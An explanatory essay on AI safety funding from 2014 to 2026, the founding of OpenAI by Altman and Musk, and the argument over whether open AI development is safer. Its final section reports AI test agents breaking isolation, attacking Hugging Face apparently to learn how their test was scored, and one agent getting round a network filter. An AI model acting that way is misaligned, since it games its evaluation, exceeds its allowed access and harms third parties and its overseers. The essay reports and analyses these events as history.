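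The new grants could start on 1 September 2018, the day after the last of the old ones ended. But the second competition was less than a third the size of the first, so it could not have kept funding most of the original teams even if all of them had worked on AGI.

Conn confirms that the $2 million came from Musk's original pledge. With the $6 million for the first competition, this accounts for $8 million of the $10 million. FLI does not explain in the announcement or the annual report what happened to the rest. Some of it may have gone toward increasing the 2015 teams' grants.

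### Spending on AI safety from 2014 to 2026

Nobody has measured AI safety spending in the same way throughout this period. The figures for 2014 to 2017 come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of AI Impacts, one of FLI's grantees. Those for 2019 and 2022 come from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The 2019 figure is an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and the 2022 figure is the combined total for four funds. The last two figures are sums of the amounts listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants, updated on 1 November 2026.

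| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending by MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending on work explicitly about existential risk from AI, including rough guesses for companies |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | As for 2015 |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast on the same basis |
| 2019 | About $40 million | Spending by the effective altruism movement |
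| 2022 | About $117 million | Grants from four funds |
| 2025 | About $566 million | Grants from eight philanthropic funders |
| 2026 | About $1.85 billion | What 13 philanthropic funders expected to give |

Musk's gift barely affects the figure for 2015. AI Impacts counted money when researchers spent it, and assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing until 2016 because universities take months to pass money on. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and from companies starting to employ safety researchers.

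The post assumed that grantees spent 37% of their grant money in 2016. That would be about $2.5 million, or more than a third of all the spending it counted, which suggests that FLI's competition substantially enlarged the field. But the post counted all of FLI's projects as safety work, so any existing research that was relabelled as safety would appear as growth. The post also assumed that each industry researcher cost $300,000 a year, so when several people moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, the spending figure rose a lot even though their moves added no researchers.

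By 2022, Open Philanthropy was spending about $73 million a year on AI safety. The $117 million total also includes about $32 million from the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and some of its grantees may never have received their money. The total excludes company research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimated that the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

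The 2025 estimate leaves out companies' own research too, as well as most government spending, but it overcounts in other ways. Manifund warns that some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. Its largest entry is $409 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and field-building that year was $351 million. Manifund also counts all of the $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, while *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of the fund's grants, or about $29 million, as AI. Even Coefficient's narrower figure is more than 100 times what AI Impacts counted for the whole field in 2015.

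The total for 2026 is much less certain. It includes $1 billion from Coefficient, but that is its planned spending on all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Another $250 million is Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it still hadn't published a list of recipients.

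The next largest funders on Manifund's list are Longview Philanthropy, which mostly advises other donors and was expected to direct $200 million in 2026, and the European foundations Macroscopic and Astralis, at about $100 million each. Musk is not on the list, but Tallinn and Moskovitz, who were both funding the field by 2015, still fund it. In 2026 they jointly financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

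FLI made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, almost exactly the headline total for its 37 grants in 2015. Manifund left FLI out of the main table. A competition of that size would no longer stand out, because a single organisation can now receive far more. Coefficient gave Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*.

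## How Altman and Musk came to found OpenAI

In February and March 2015, while FLI's reviewers were reading the first grant applications, Altman published a two-part essay called "Machine intelligence" on his blog. He wanted governments to regulate the development of advanced AI, and didn't mention building any himself. He then published "Technology predictions", a short post listing confident forecasts that had failed, including Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear energy. It ends with a view he attributed to many otherwise smart people in 2015, that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous".

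### Altman's case for regulation

Altman wrote in the essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He argued that a machine pursuing some goal of its own might get rid of people without malice, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without hating them. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

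He thought such a machine was probably decades away, and admitted that researchers had made little progress in 40 years on the hardest parts, such as learning and creativity. But he thought human intelligence might come from a few simple algorithms running on a lot of computing power. If so, researchers could be one discovery away without knowing it. Progress might look slow and then suddenly accelerate once software could improve itself.

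The second part of the essay proposed regulation that would:

- monitor progress, by looking for groups that were training or using powerful AI and by having companies regularly show regulators what their systems could do;
- require safeguards, such as keeping advanced systems off networks, having a person approve each round of self-improvement, and getting outsiders to review parts of the code;
- require the first superhuman system to do no harm to humanity, to detect other such systems without acting against them, and otherwise to have no effect on the world;
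- provide plenty of funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research;
- begin working out how people and superhuman machines could live together in the long term.

Altman didn't expect the safeguards to prevent much beyond accidental errors, and said nobody knew how to build a system that would obey the third rule. He therefore wanted intensive safety research to start immediately, and described it as almost entirely separate from the work then being done to make AI more capable. He thought the American government would need a new agency because it had lost the technology industry's trust. He expected investors and large companies to avoid breaking major laws, and thought American companies were far enough ahead to keep their lead under a little regulation.

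Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario" Amodei, who would soon argue for safety proposals on FLI's review panel. The others included Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and Muehlhauser of MIRI, so Altman was already getting advice from people who were deciding how to fund the field.

### A "Manhattan Project for AI"

Most of what happened next is known only from emails that Musk and OpenAI made public during a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, in which he accused Altman and others of betraying the laboratory's non-profit purpose. The trial began on 27 April 2026 and ended on 18 May, when the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whose account of 2015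 was right.

The emails date from the time of the planning, years before the dispute, so they are good evidence of what Altman and Musk proposed to each other on particular days. They are weaker evidence of everything the two men considered, because each side chose which emails to publicise and much of the planning took place in phone calls and meetings.

On 25 May, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. Under his plan, a non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what people make at a successful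 startup. He added that they would support all regulation. Musk replied that night that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, from Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents.

Altman had written in his essay that regulation should ideally slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", without saying who they were or mentioning Google. In private, he now suggested that Y Combinator should try to beat Google.

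By 24 June Altman had a plan, which Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces. The laboratory's mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". A future in which many people had access to AI seemed safest to him, and he wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View.

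This mission fits badly with the rule he had proposed in March, under which the first superhuman system would do nothing except look for others like it. An AI system that gives individuals more power clearly affects the world. He may, however, have been thinking of general AI as an earlier and less dangerous stage.

Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide. The version of the email released in 2024 hid three of their names. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of the trial exhibits, gives all five: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Moskovitz, whose foundation was about to pay for part of FLI's grants programme. All five were known for their work in technology, and Altman suggested no outside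 body that could overrule them. He wrote that the person running the research probably shouldn't be on the board, which would have separated the people trying to build the system from the people deciding how to use it.

Altman also mentioned a letter calling for regulation. He wanted to release it after the laboratory was under way, with a message that the work had made him think about what constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off, and suspected that more people would support the letter once it was public. The delay could have made the letter more persuasive, because a warning from someone building AI is harder to dismiss as ignorant. It also meant that the laboratory would exist before its founders asked for restrictions on such laboratories.

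Musk's whole reply was "Agree on all".

### What Y Combinator supplied

Altman created a home for the project in YC Research, a non-profit laboratory he announced on 7 October. In *YC Research*, Altman (2015) argued that startups are poorly suited to work that takes a very long time, involves very open-ended questions or produces technology no single company should own. He said he was giving $10 million of his own money and would be happy for a project to take 25 years. The laboratory would start with one group, which he expected to announce in a month or two, but he didn't say that the group would work on AI.

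Altman promised a process for handling potentially dangerous technology. Otherwise, the researchers would decide when to release their work, and anyone could use the resulting intellectual property for free, VentureBeat reported. In a question-and-answer session soon afterwards, Altman still wouldn't name the research areas, though VentureBeat put the planned commitment to YC Research projects at more than $100 million. Technochrone (2015), a blog that reposted the coverage, quotes him saying that "very rich people and large organizations" had contacted him to offer money. Y Combinator's reputation could evidently attract donors to a laboratory before they knew what it would study.

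Y Combinator could also help with pay. A non-profit has no shares to give its staff, while Google and Facebook could offer AI researchers large amounts of stock. Researchers at YC Research would get equity in Y Combinator on top of their salaries, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Y Combinator Ignites More Innovation through New Non-Profit*. They would profit if the accelerator's startups did well. Altman had told Musk in June that this would reduce conflicts of interest, because the reward would not depend on what the researchers built. They could then recommend delaying a powerful system without reducing their own pay.

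In February 2016, Brockman told Musk that members of the founding team were getting a $275,000 salary and 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. Brockman valued 0.12% at $125,000, or about $750,000 when the stock could be sold in eight years, although he admitted that it was hard to value. On those figures, a founding member's stock was worth roughly $260,000 at the time and might eventually be worth $1.6 million. One member of the team had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's laboratory, so joining OpenAI could still mean giving up a lot of money.

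### The argument over independence

Musk's main worry was control. In October, Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment, asked for another $30 million over five years, and said he hoped to have Gates "locked down next week", according to The Verge. He proposed a Safety Board that would begin with Musk and himself and might add three more members over the next year. The board would act as a "second key", so the researchers could not release anything dangerous on their own. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

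On 20 November, Altman sent a more formal version. The laboratory would be a Delaware non-profit called YC AI. Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher at Google, would sit on the board and elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws and the researchers' contracts would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. This safety rule was more specific than anything the founders announced in December.

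Musk objected that YC AI sounded like a subsidiary of Y Combinator, and wanted it to be independent but supported by Y Combinator. He also disliked combining a non-profit salary with Y Combinator stock, which he thought "muddies the alignment of incentives". He thought it would probably be better to have a standard C corporation, the usual legal form for an American company with shareholders, and a non-profit alongside it.

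Musk and Altman both had a point about the Y Combinator stock. Y Combinator had stakes in hundreds of companies, so one research result would barely change the stock's value. But a researcher who owned the stock would still have some reason to choose work that the startups could use. Equity in the laboratory itself would have created a much more direct conflict, because its staff could have become rich by releasing a profitable system too early.

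Musk seems to have changed his mind about the legal form within days. In another November email, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", meaning a tax-exempt charity and nothing else. He still wanted it to eventually earn more than it spent, but the surplus would go into its reserves. He also described a great call with Greg Brockman, until recently the chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Brockman had thanked Musk for a call on 22 November, so Musk probably wrote this email that day or soon afterwards, having already suggested the C corporation.

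The order matters because both sides later relied on this period in their dispute. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline under the title *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, in which the entry for November 2015 records only that Musk questioned the non-profit form. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about his early emails on a standard for-profit company, as PBS reported. The timeline entry is accurate, but leaves out that Musk soon argued for a pure charity. A reader who saw only the later email would get the opposite impression. (OpenAI made a similar complaint about Musk. In OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, it accused his lawyers of quoting Brockman's diary selectively.)

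They compromised on pay. Staff would get cash bonuses by default but could convert them into stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Musk could arrange the SpaceX stock because the company was private. Altman still suggested sharing a building with Y Combinator and borrowing its lawyers. Musk also offered driving data from Tesla and proposed the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Musk had hoped to stay in the background, but accepted that he would have to "bite the bullet on admitting real involvement".

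OpenAI kept some ties to Y Combinator. In 2016, Musk's first donations went through YC Org, another non-profit, because OpenAI wasn't ready to receive them. That July, he told his adviser Jared Birchall that he was "a little worried that it is being managed as an extension of Y Combinator".

### From YC AI to OpenAI

On 22 November, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*. Musk wanted it to be less about Y Combinator and to appeal more to the general public. He also thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) confirms that the $1 billion figure was his idea. There was later a separate dispute over how much of it the donors had paid.

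The founders changed a good deal in the three weeks before the launch:

| | Draft, November 2015 | Announcement, 11 December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | YC AI | OpenAI |
| YC Research | Parent organisation | One of the donors |
| Funding commitments | More than $100 million | $1 billion |
| Altman and Musk | Advisers | Co-chairs |
| Type of AI discussed | AGI | "Human-level AI" |
| Most serious danger | Existential risk | Damage to society |
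| Sharing research | Free, with an exception for safety | "Strongly encouraged" |

They may have dropped the phrase "existential risk" to help with recruiting. Musk wrote on 8 December that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". Bengio, one of OpenAI's advisers, was among the researchers who worried about fear-mongering. In his draft of the opening, Musk conceded that the pay was low compared with other offers, but the published version instead described the work as difficult.

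This edit was sensible because salaries were about to rise. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day, and asked to increase salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Brockman later wrote that OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000, from $175,000, the day after the launch.

OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. Sutskever was research director and Brockman chief technology officer. The seven other founding members included Andrej Karpathy, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. The advisers included Bengio and Abbeel, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game.

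The individual donors were Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator. Amazon's cloud computing business, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC Research also contributed. Fortune (2015) noted that the laboratory expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion over the next few years. Gates, Omidyar and Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted as governors in June, were not among the donors. Thiel had also been one of the largest donors to MIRI, whose theorists feared the superintelligence that OpenAI's engineers might build.

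The founders said little about safety research. They acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", and wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. But they named no safety team or research topics and set aside no share of the budget for safety work. They left out the Safety Board and the rule requiring consent for dangerous releases, and they did not call for regulation.

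OpenAI's announcement originally contained one reference to safety that has since disappeared. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied the text onto FLI's website the same day, including the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Brockman and Sutskever's *OpenAI wants to ensure artificial intelligence becomes an "extension of individual human*, a copy from 12 December, has the same wording. OpenAI's own page now reads "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The change may have been made by 17 December, when Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the phrase without "safely", though the blogger could have shortened it himself.

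The announcement was a recruiting notice, and what it left out doesn't prove that the founders had lost interest in safety. OpenAI's tax return for 2016 lists building a safety team among the year's accomplishments. But an outsider reading the announcement in December 2015 couldn't have known that Altman had privately called safety a first-class requirement, or that he and Musk had discussed a board with the power to stop a release.

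### Why they wanted to build it themselves

Altman and Musk never wrote out their whole argument in one place, but it can be put together from the essay and the emails:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing advanced AI.
2. What happens with the first superhuman system will matter enormously.
3. Google will probably get there first, and it would be dangerous for one company to have that much power.
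4. The safest future is one in which many people have powerful AI.
5. A non-profit with a good mission can recruit enough of the best researchers to compete with Google.

They concluded that they should start such a non-profit, try to build general AI before Google did, and spread the benefits widely.

Musk gave more weight to the third premise when he testified in court about these events. He said Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He also traced OpenAI to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he said had called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than about AI's. Fortune (2026) described him as attributing OpenAI's founding entirely to that insult. The argument may well explain why Musk was receptive, but it can't fully explain the founding, because in the emails Altman proposed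 the laboratory and named Google as the rival to beat.

The first premise only weakly supports the conclusion. People who can't stop a technology may still be able to slow it down, which is part of what Altman had wanted regulation to do in March. Starting OpenAI also left Google's laboratory in place. The plan could make the world safer if OpenAI got ahead of Google or persuaded it to be more careful, but if OpenAI mainly gave Google a reason to hurry, there would be less time for the safety research that Altman had said should start at once. DeepMind's reported counteroffers suggest that competition for staff, at least, began before OpenAI had published anything.

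The third and fourth premises are also about who controls AI. Altman had warned in February about a different problem, a machine that nobody controls. Giving such a machine to a non-profit, or to a million people, does not improve its goal. To improve the goal, the founders would have needed the technical research that Altman had described as separate from ordinary AI work.

FLI paid other people to do this research. Its approach could work no matter who built general AI first, since Google could use a good method for learning human preferences as easily as anyone else, but no company had to use it. Altman and Musk wanted to be present when someone built general AI, with the authority to decide what happened next. They would also have the computers and deep learning experts that FLI's small grants had mostly failed to reach. After the December raise, OpenAI's starting salary was $275,000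 a year, about 50% more than FLI's average award to a whole team.

To get that access, OpenAI had to make AI more capable. In the November draft, its founders planned to work towards "the next set of breakthroughs in unsupervised and reinforcement learning". FLI's rules for a competition that Musk was paying for excluded research whose only purpose was to produce such breakthroughs.

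## Whether building AI openly was a way to make it safer

On the day they announced OpenAI, Altman and Musk told the journalist Steven Levy why they thought it would make AI safer. Musk said people disagreed about whether the world should have many AIs or only a few, and that "probably many is good". Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence. He said they would be open source, with code that anyone could use and change, so Google wouldn't be the only one to have them.

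Slate Star Codex quotes the part of the interview where Levy asked whether building AI openly would also empower Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman replied that most people are good and together can contain the few who aren't, and he thought many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said it would be much worse if Dr. Evil got a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else, because nothing could counteract it.

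### What the argument assumes

Suppose a hundred companies have similar AI systems and one company uses its system to rob banks. The other 99 can use theirs to find the banks' weak points first and to trace the thief. For this to work in general, several things have to be true:

- Defending against an AI-assisted attack is not much harder than carrying one out.
- No system gets far ahead of all the others.
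- People can control the systems they have, so the main danger is misuse.
- Sharing the code is enough to share the power.

Nick Bostrom questioned all of these claims in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He gives the example of a microorganism that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. If one owner of the technology releases the organism, ninety-nine responsible owners can't make up for it, and every additional owner makes a release more likely.

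The assumption about code is also doubtful. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computers and data will be ahead. Popular Science's launch-day report, *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel*, described a field dominated by research universities and by internet companies with huge computing infrastructures, such as Google and Facebook. Open code alone could therefore have left Google, the company that most worried Altman and Musk, in a very strong position.

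### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog, published "Should AI Be Open?" six days after the launch. He thought it was a mistake to focus on a villain like Dr. Evil, because asking who will use a superhuman AI assumes that someone can control it. He joked that if Dr. Evil could control the first superintelligence, people should declare victory, since that was more than they had any right to expect.

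He proposed thinking about a race between Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral instead. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test hers for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral wants only to finish first, and he has the advantage because skipping the tests is faster. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join her and give her a large head start. If she then publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

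Alexander was most worried about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence within weeks. He pointed out that evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but people took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. In a hard takeoff, many AIs would not have time to balance each other. He accepted that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

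AI has progressed quickly since then, but over years rather than weeks, and by late 2026 several companies had systems of broadly similar ability. This is closer to the case in which Alexander thought openness could work. His other worry, that people may be unable to control the systems, remains, and a slow takeoff so far doesn't rule out a faster one later.

Alexander was less convincing on concentrated power. He noted that competitors had overtaken Microsoft after people feared its dominance, and he expected governments to break up an AI monopoly. But a company with a superhuman AI might be much harder to regulate than one with a popular operating system. He also argued, correctly, that even rule by Google would be nowhere near as bad as extinction, but the choice also depends on how likely each outcome is, and he gave no estimates.

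### How openness can use up a lead

Bostrom separated two problems that the founders had treated as one. The control problem is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who have such a system to use it for the common good. Openness might help with the political problem while making the control problem worse.

His main argument was about time. Some safety work may depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody can do it in advance. Bostrom supposed that designing and testing the controls takes six months after everything else works. Whether the leader can afford six months depends on how far behind the competitors are. Suppose the closest one is nine months behind if the leader keeps its research secret, and two months behind if it publishes everything:

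| | Secret research | Open research |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's system works | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Leader finishes the safety work | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| Closest rival's system works | Month 9 | Month 2 |
| Leader's margin | 3 months to spare | 4 months too late |

If research is open, the leading developer has to launch an unsafe system or risk letting a rival do so, whereas secrecy would let it make its system safe and still launch first.

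The rival might also spend six months on safety. But openness increases the number of rivals, and one careless laboratory is enough to cause a disaster. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of skipping the safety work, the chance that at least one skips it is 36% with two rivals and 89% with ten.

A small lead also makes it harder for a laboratory to accept a weaker system for the sake of safety. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a laboratory that chooses it may lose its lead to a close competitor.

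The numbers in the table are illustrative, and Bostrom had no data on how much publishing shortens a lead. He called his conclusions tentative. He also thought that openness might do very little harm in 2016, because if advanced AI was still far off, most of the research would have spread anyway before it arrived. A laboratory could also start out open and become secretive later. Bostrom pointed out that a policy a laboratory can reverse isn't a credible commitment to share advanced AI, so it gives no guarantee to people who hope openness will prevent a monopoly.

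### What openness could still do

The best safety argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes. A laboratory gets constant feedback on whether its system is capable, because the system either does the task or fails. It gets much less feedback on whether the system is safe, so it can stay too optimistic about safety for longer. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they don't profit from the system's abilities. If their help cut the safety work in the table from six months to two, a two-month lead would be just long enough to finish it.

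Laboratories can get some of this benefit without sharing everything. Bostrom thought they should share their safety techniques, their goals and how they make decisions, and that this would build trust between competitors. Krakovna (2016), one of FLI's founders, asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. She thought people were right to fear that a small group would create AGI and decide its values.

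That fear is the other good reason for openness, since building a safe AI that obeys a dictator solves only the control problem. Bostrom agreed that closer competition would make it harder for one group to take all the benefits. Competitors would also have less reason to cut corners if they expected a share of the benefits even after losing the race. He found the case for openness stronger for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1% of them die each year and so they have more to gain from getting the benefits of AI early. But he thought openness would probably increase existential risk overall through its effect on the political problem, partly because a world of many independent powers might be unable to agree on banning something like the cheap microorganism.

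Bill Hibbard answered Alexander more directly in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted the public to overwhelmingly support transparency and oppose large, secret AI projects. He argued that the amount of computing power needed for the first human-level AI was relevant to whether there would be a fast takeoff. If only a few organisations can afford the computers, a careless person can't just download the plans and build the system. This makes openness less dangerous, but it also undermines Altman's hope of empowering everyone, because ordinary people couldn't run the system either.

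Another problem with Altman's hope that many AIs would restrain a bad one is that laboratories building on the same published code may produce systems that share a flaw and fail together. A hundred such systems could be less effective at checking each other than five with different designs.

### How OpenAI became less open

OpenAI's founders changed their position quickly, at least in private. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded them an email from someone who had linked to Alexander's essay and warned that releasing AI openly might increase the danger. The sender's name is redacted in the copy released in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever replied within the hour that he expected it would "make sense to start being less open" as advanced AI came nearer. He took the name OpenAI to mean that everyone should share in AI's benefits, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science". He still considered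 sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

Three weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The founders may have seen a good objection and changed their minds, as Alexander had hoped. They didn't keep the change secret for long. In March, Brockman drafted an answer for a Wired fact-checker saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But the email from Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, shows that within a month of the launch he saw open research partly as a way to recruit people and expected to give it up when it would matter most.

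By the time it had 60 full-time staff, OpenAI had also changed its official wording, promising to distribute the benefits of AGI widely rather than AI itself. Benefits such as cheap medicine designed by an AI system make people better off, but don't give them a way to stop Dr. Evil.

OpenAI published a charter in 2018, and Jack Clark of OpenAI introduced it to Congress as new in written testimony that April. He also mentioned the laboratory's "substantial investment" in safety research (Clark, 2018). In the charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This is close to what Bostrom had recommended. The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's tax returns and found that, the same year, it removed a sentence about wanting to "openly share our plans and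 capabilities" from its mission statement. Bostrom had thought sharing plans was among the most useful kinds of openness, since it lets outsiders prepare without giving them the code.

The first well-known test of the new policy was GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent text. In February 2019, OpenAI released only a small version because it feared that people would use the largest one for spam, fake news and impersonation. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University had already built and released their own version of the full model, so withholding GPT-2 had delayed public access to such a model by about six months. A delay of that length could be enough for a laboratory to finish some safety work, but withholding a model can't keep a dangerous technology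 away from people indefinitely.

OpenAI never released the full code and weights of GPT-3 (2020) or GPT-4 (2023), and customers used the models through its servers. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change its behaviour. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered, because either one would lead a company to keep the same things secret.

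In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models closed. Before the release, its researchers tried training the larger model to help with biological and cyber attacks, and judged that even this version fell short of the company's "High" danger level. OpenAI gave the models away partly because they weren't powerful enough to be very dangerous. This is a sensible way to decide what to release, but it reverses Altman's 2015 argument that everyone should have the most powerful AI so that nobody could dominate.

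Altman still used the language of 2015 in an April 2026 statement of principles, promising to resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few" (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI (2026) repeated the promise in its policy agenda that June. But The Decoder noticed that he offered people access to AGI without mentioning a range of competing providers. A million customers of one company have the same AI, and the company can change it or cut them off, so they are poorly placed to stop the company from dominating.

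Closed models are a better answer to Levy's question than open ones were, because the company can refuse Dr. Evil's requests and close his account. Altman also accepted in OpenAI's *Our principles* that the company might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That position is reasonable, but it relies on trusting OpenAI, and the founders originally argued that people shouldn't have to trust one company.

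### Whether a safety-minded laboratory at the frontier helps

OpenAI could give up openness because it had a second argument for existing. It wrote in its charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to deal with AGI's effects on society. A leading laboratory can test safety methods on the most capable systems, and other companies and governments have reason to listen to it.

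This reasoning is dangerous because anyone can use it. Clark made a similar argument about countries when he testified to Congress that leading in AI would let the United States coordinate the global response. If every laboratory and country thinks it should lead because it is the most responsible, they will all go faster.

OpenAI tried to address the risk of a race in its charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would typically happen when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The promise was unusual for a laboratory, but OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was safe enough to deserve help. The promise also applies only near the end of a race, while a new laboratory may speed up competition as soon as it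 starts hiring.

OpenAI's safety methods are probably the best evidence that building AI openly was a way to make it safer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models using people's ratings and helps language models refuse some harmful requests. But RLHF also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and their success gave competitors a reason to develop AI faster.

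OpenAI and its competitors also published thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises to add protections. These thresholds have had some effect. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities.

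Promises to stop development have been harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Bostrom had predicted this problem ten years earlier.

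### The break-in and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

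Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, which supports the argument for outside scrutiny. More than half of these agents took part in the attack, a bad sign for the hope that many AIs will restrain the dangerous ones. However, Altman had imagined AIs with many different owners, while these agents all belonged to one laboratory and were in the same test. Their behaviour fits Bostrom's warning about similar systems failing together.

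The incident is stronger evidence about whether developers can control AI. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the problem was not a malicious person with a powerful tool. OpenAI had a safety team and published thresholds, but it still lost control of systems it was testing for dangerous abilities.

OpenAI then slowed down. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, it stopped another run after an agent got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had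 planned to release in October.

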